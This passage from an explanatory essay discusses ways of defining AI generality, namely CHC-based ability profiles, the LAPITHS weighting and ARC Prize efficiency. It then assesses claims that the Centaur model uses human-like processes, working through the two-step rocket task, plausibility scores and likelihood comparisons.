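### Definitions built on human abilities

Another approach tests many abilities separately. The list of abilities usually comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which groups human abilities into three layers: general ability at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing in the middle, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Psychologists built the theory largely from correlations between people's test scores.

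In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognitive abilities to define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They tested ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, as we would expect of models whose weights stay fixed.

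A profile like this reveals gaps well, but its total score is harder to interpret. A system that was perfect on nine abilities but couldn't store memories would score 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to someone with amnesia. They also warn that a very long context can hide this lack of memory. CHC sorts abilities by how they vary among people, and models may differ in other ways. CHC also has no category for things people can't do, such as copying a skill to another machine.

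The weight given to each ability is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement out, while *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), which also starts from CHC, gives half of its generality score to the senses and movement. A model with perfect reasoning, language and vision but no body could score at most 0.5 on that measure.

ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, rather than as a list of skills. The result then depends on whether we measure efficiency in actions or cost. Astra took fewer actions than people, but its 99.9% scoring run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game.

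### From human-like answers to human-like processes

Researchers use all these measures to infer a model's abilities from its success. They also infer human-like processes from human-like answers. Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, a model they trained on people's choices in psychology experiments and proposed as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

*Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) lists this inference among six common fallacies about using language models in place of human participants. Da Pelo and colleagues call it the ascription fallacy. They argue that Centaur's close fit is unsurprising because it was trained to predict what people choose.

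They test the claim on the two-step task. A player chooses one of two rockets. Each usually flies to its own planet, but 30% of the time it goes to the other one. The player then picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the treasure comes after a rocket has gone to the less likely planet. Someone who simply repeats what worked will take the same rocket again. Someone who plans will switch, because the other rocket reaches that planet more often. A planner values a rocket like this:

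value of a rocket = Σ (probability of reaching a planet × value of that planet)

If the planets are worth 0.8 and 0.3, the rocket that goes to the better planet 70% of the time is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the other rocket is worth 0.45. People differ in how much they plan and how much they repeat, and Centaur reproduces this variation.

Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur 0.42 out of 1 for cognitive plausibility. It gets 0.96 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure, which counts for half the total score. They credit it with only one of four features of human learning in this task, keeping information available between a choice and its result. They say it lacks a human-like memory limit, doesn't learn from each reward, and doesn't explicitly calculate the values above.

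The last two judgements are open to question. Centaur's weights stay fixed during the task, but a transformer can learn from rewards in its context. Da Pelo and colleagues infer the lack of explicit planning from Centaur's design, without searching its activations. Leela's chess network is limited in much the same way, to a single pass through its layers, but researchers found representations of future moves inside it.

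Their other argument is that ordinary language models can fit people's choices nearly as well. They gave five models retrieved information about the task's rewards. Centaur gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 60%, while the best of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, gave them about 58%. A standard psychological model reached 54%, and a coin toss would give 50%. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average log-likelihoods.)

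This comparison is weaker than it looks. Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the five models' probabilities from repeated samples, whereas Centaur's came directly from the model. The five models may also have been given information about the current trial's reward, which would have been an unfair advantage because people choose before they know the reward. When the researchers removed that information, the two models they retested fell to about 51% and 50%.

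The critique is more convincing on response times. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer when Centaur's predictions were less certain, and treated this as evidence beyond the choices. But people generally take longer over uncertain choices, so any model that predicts how uncertain a choice is should also predict some of the delay, even if, like Centaur, it doesn't slow down on those trials itself.

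So neither Centaur's fit nor a low plausibility score shows what mechanism it uses. Researchers could test this directly by looking in its activations for the chance that each rocket reaches each planet, changing that value, and checking whether Centaur switches rockets as a planner would.
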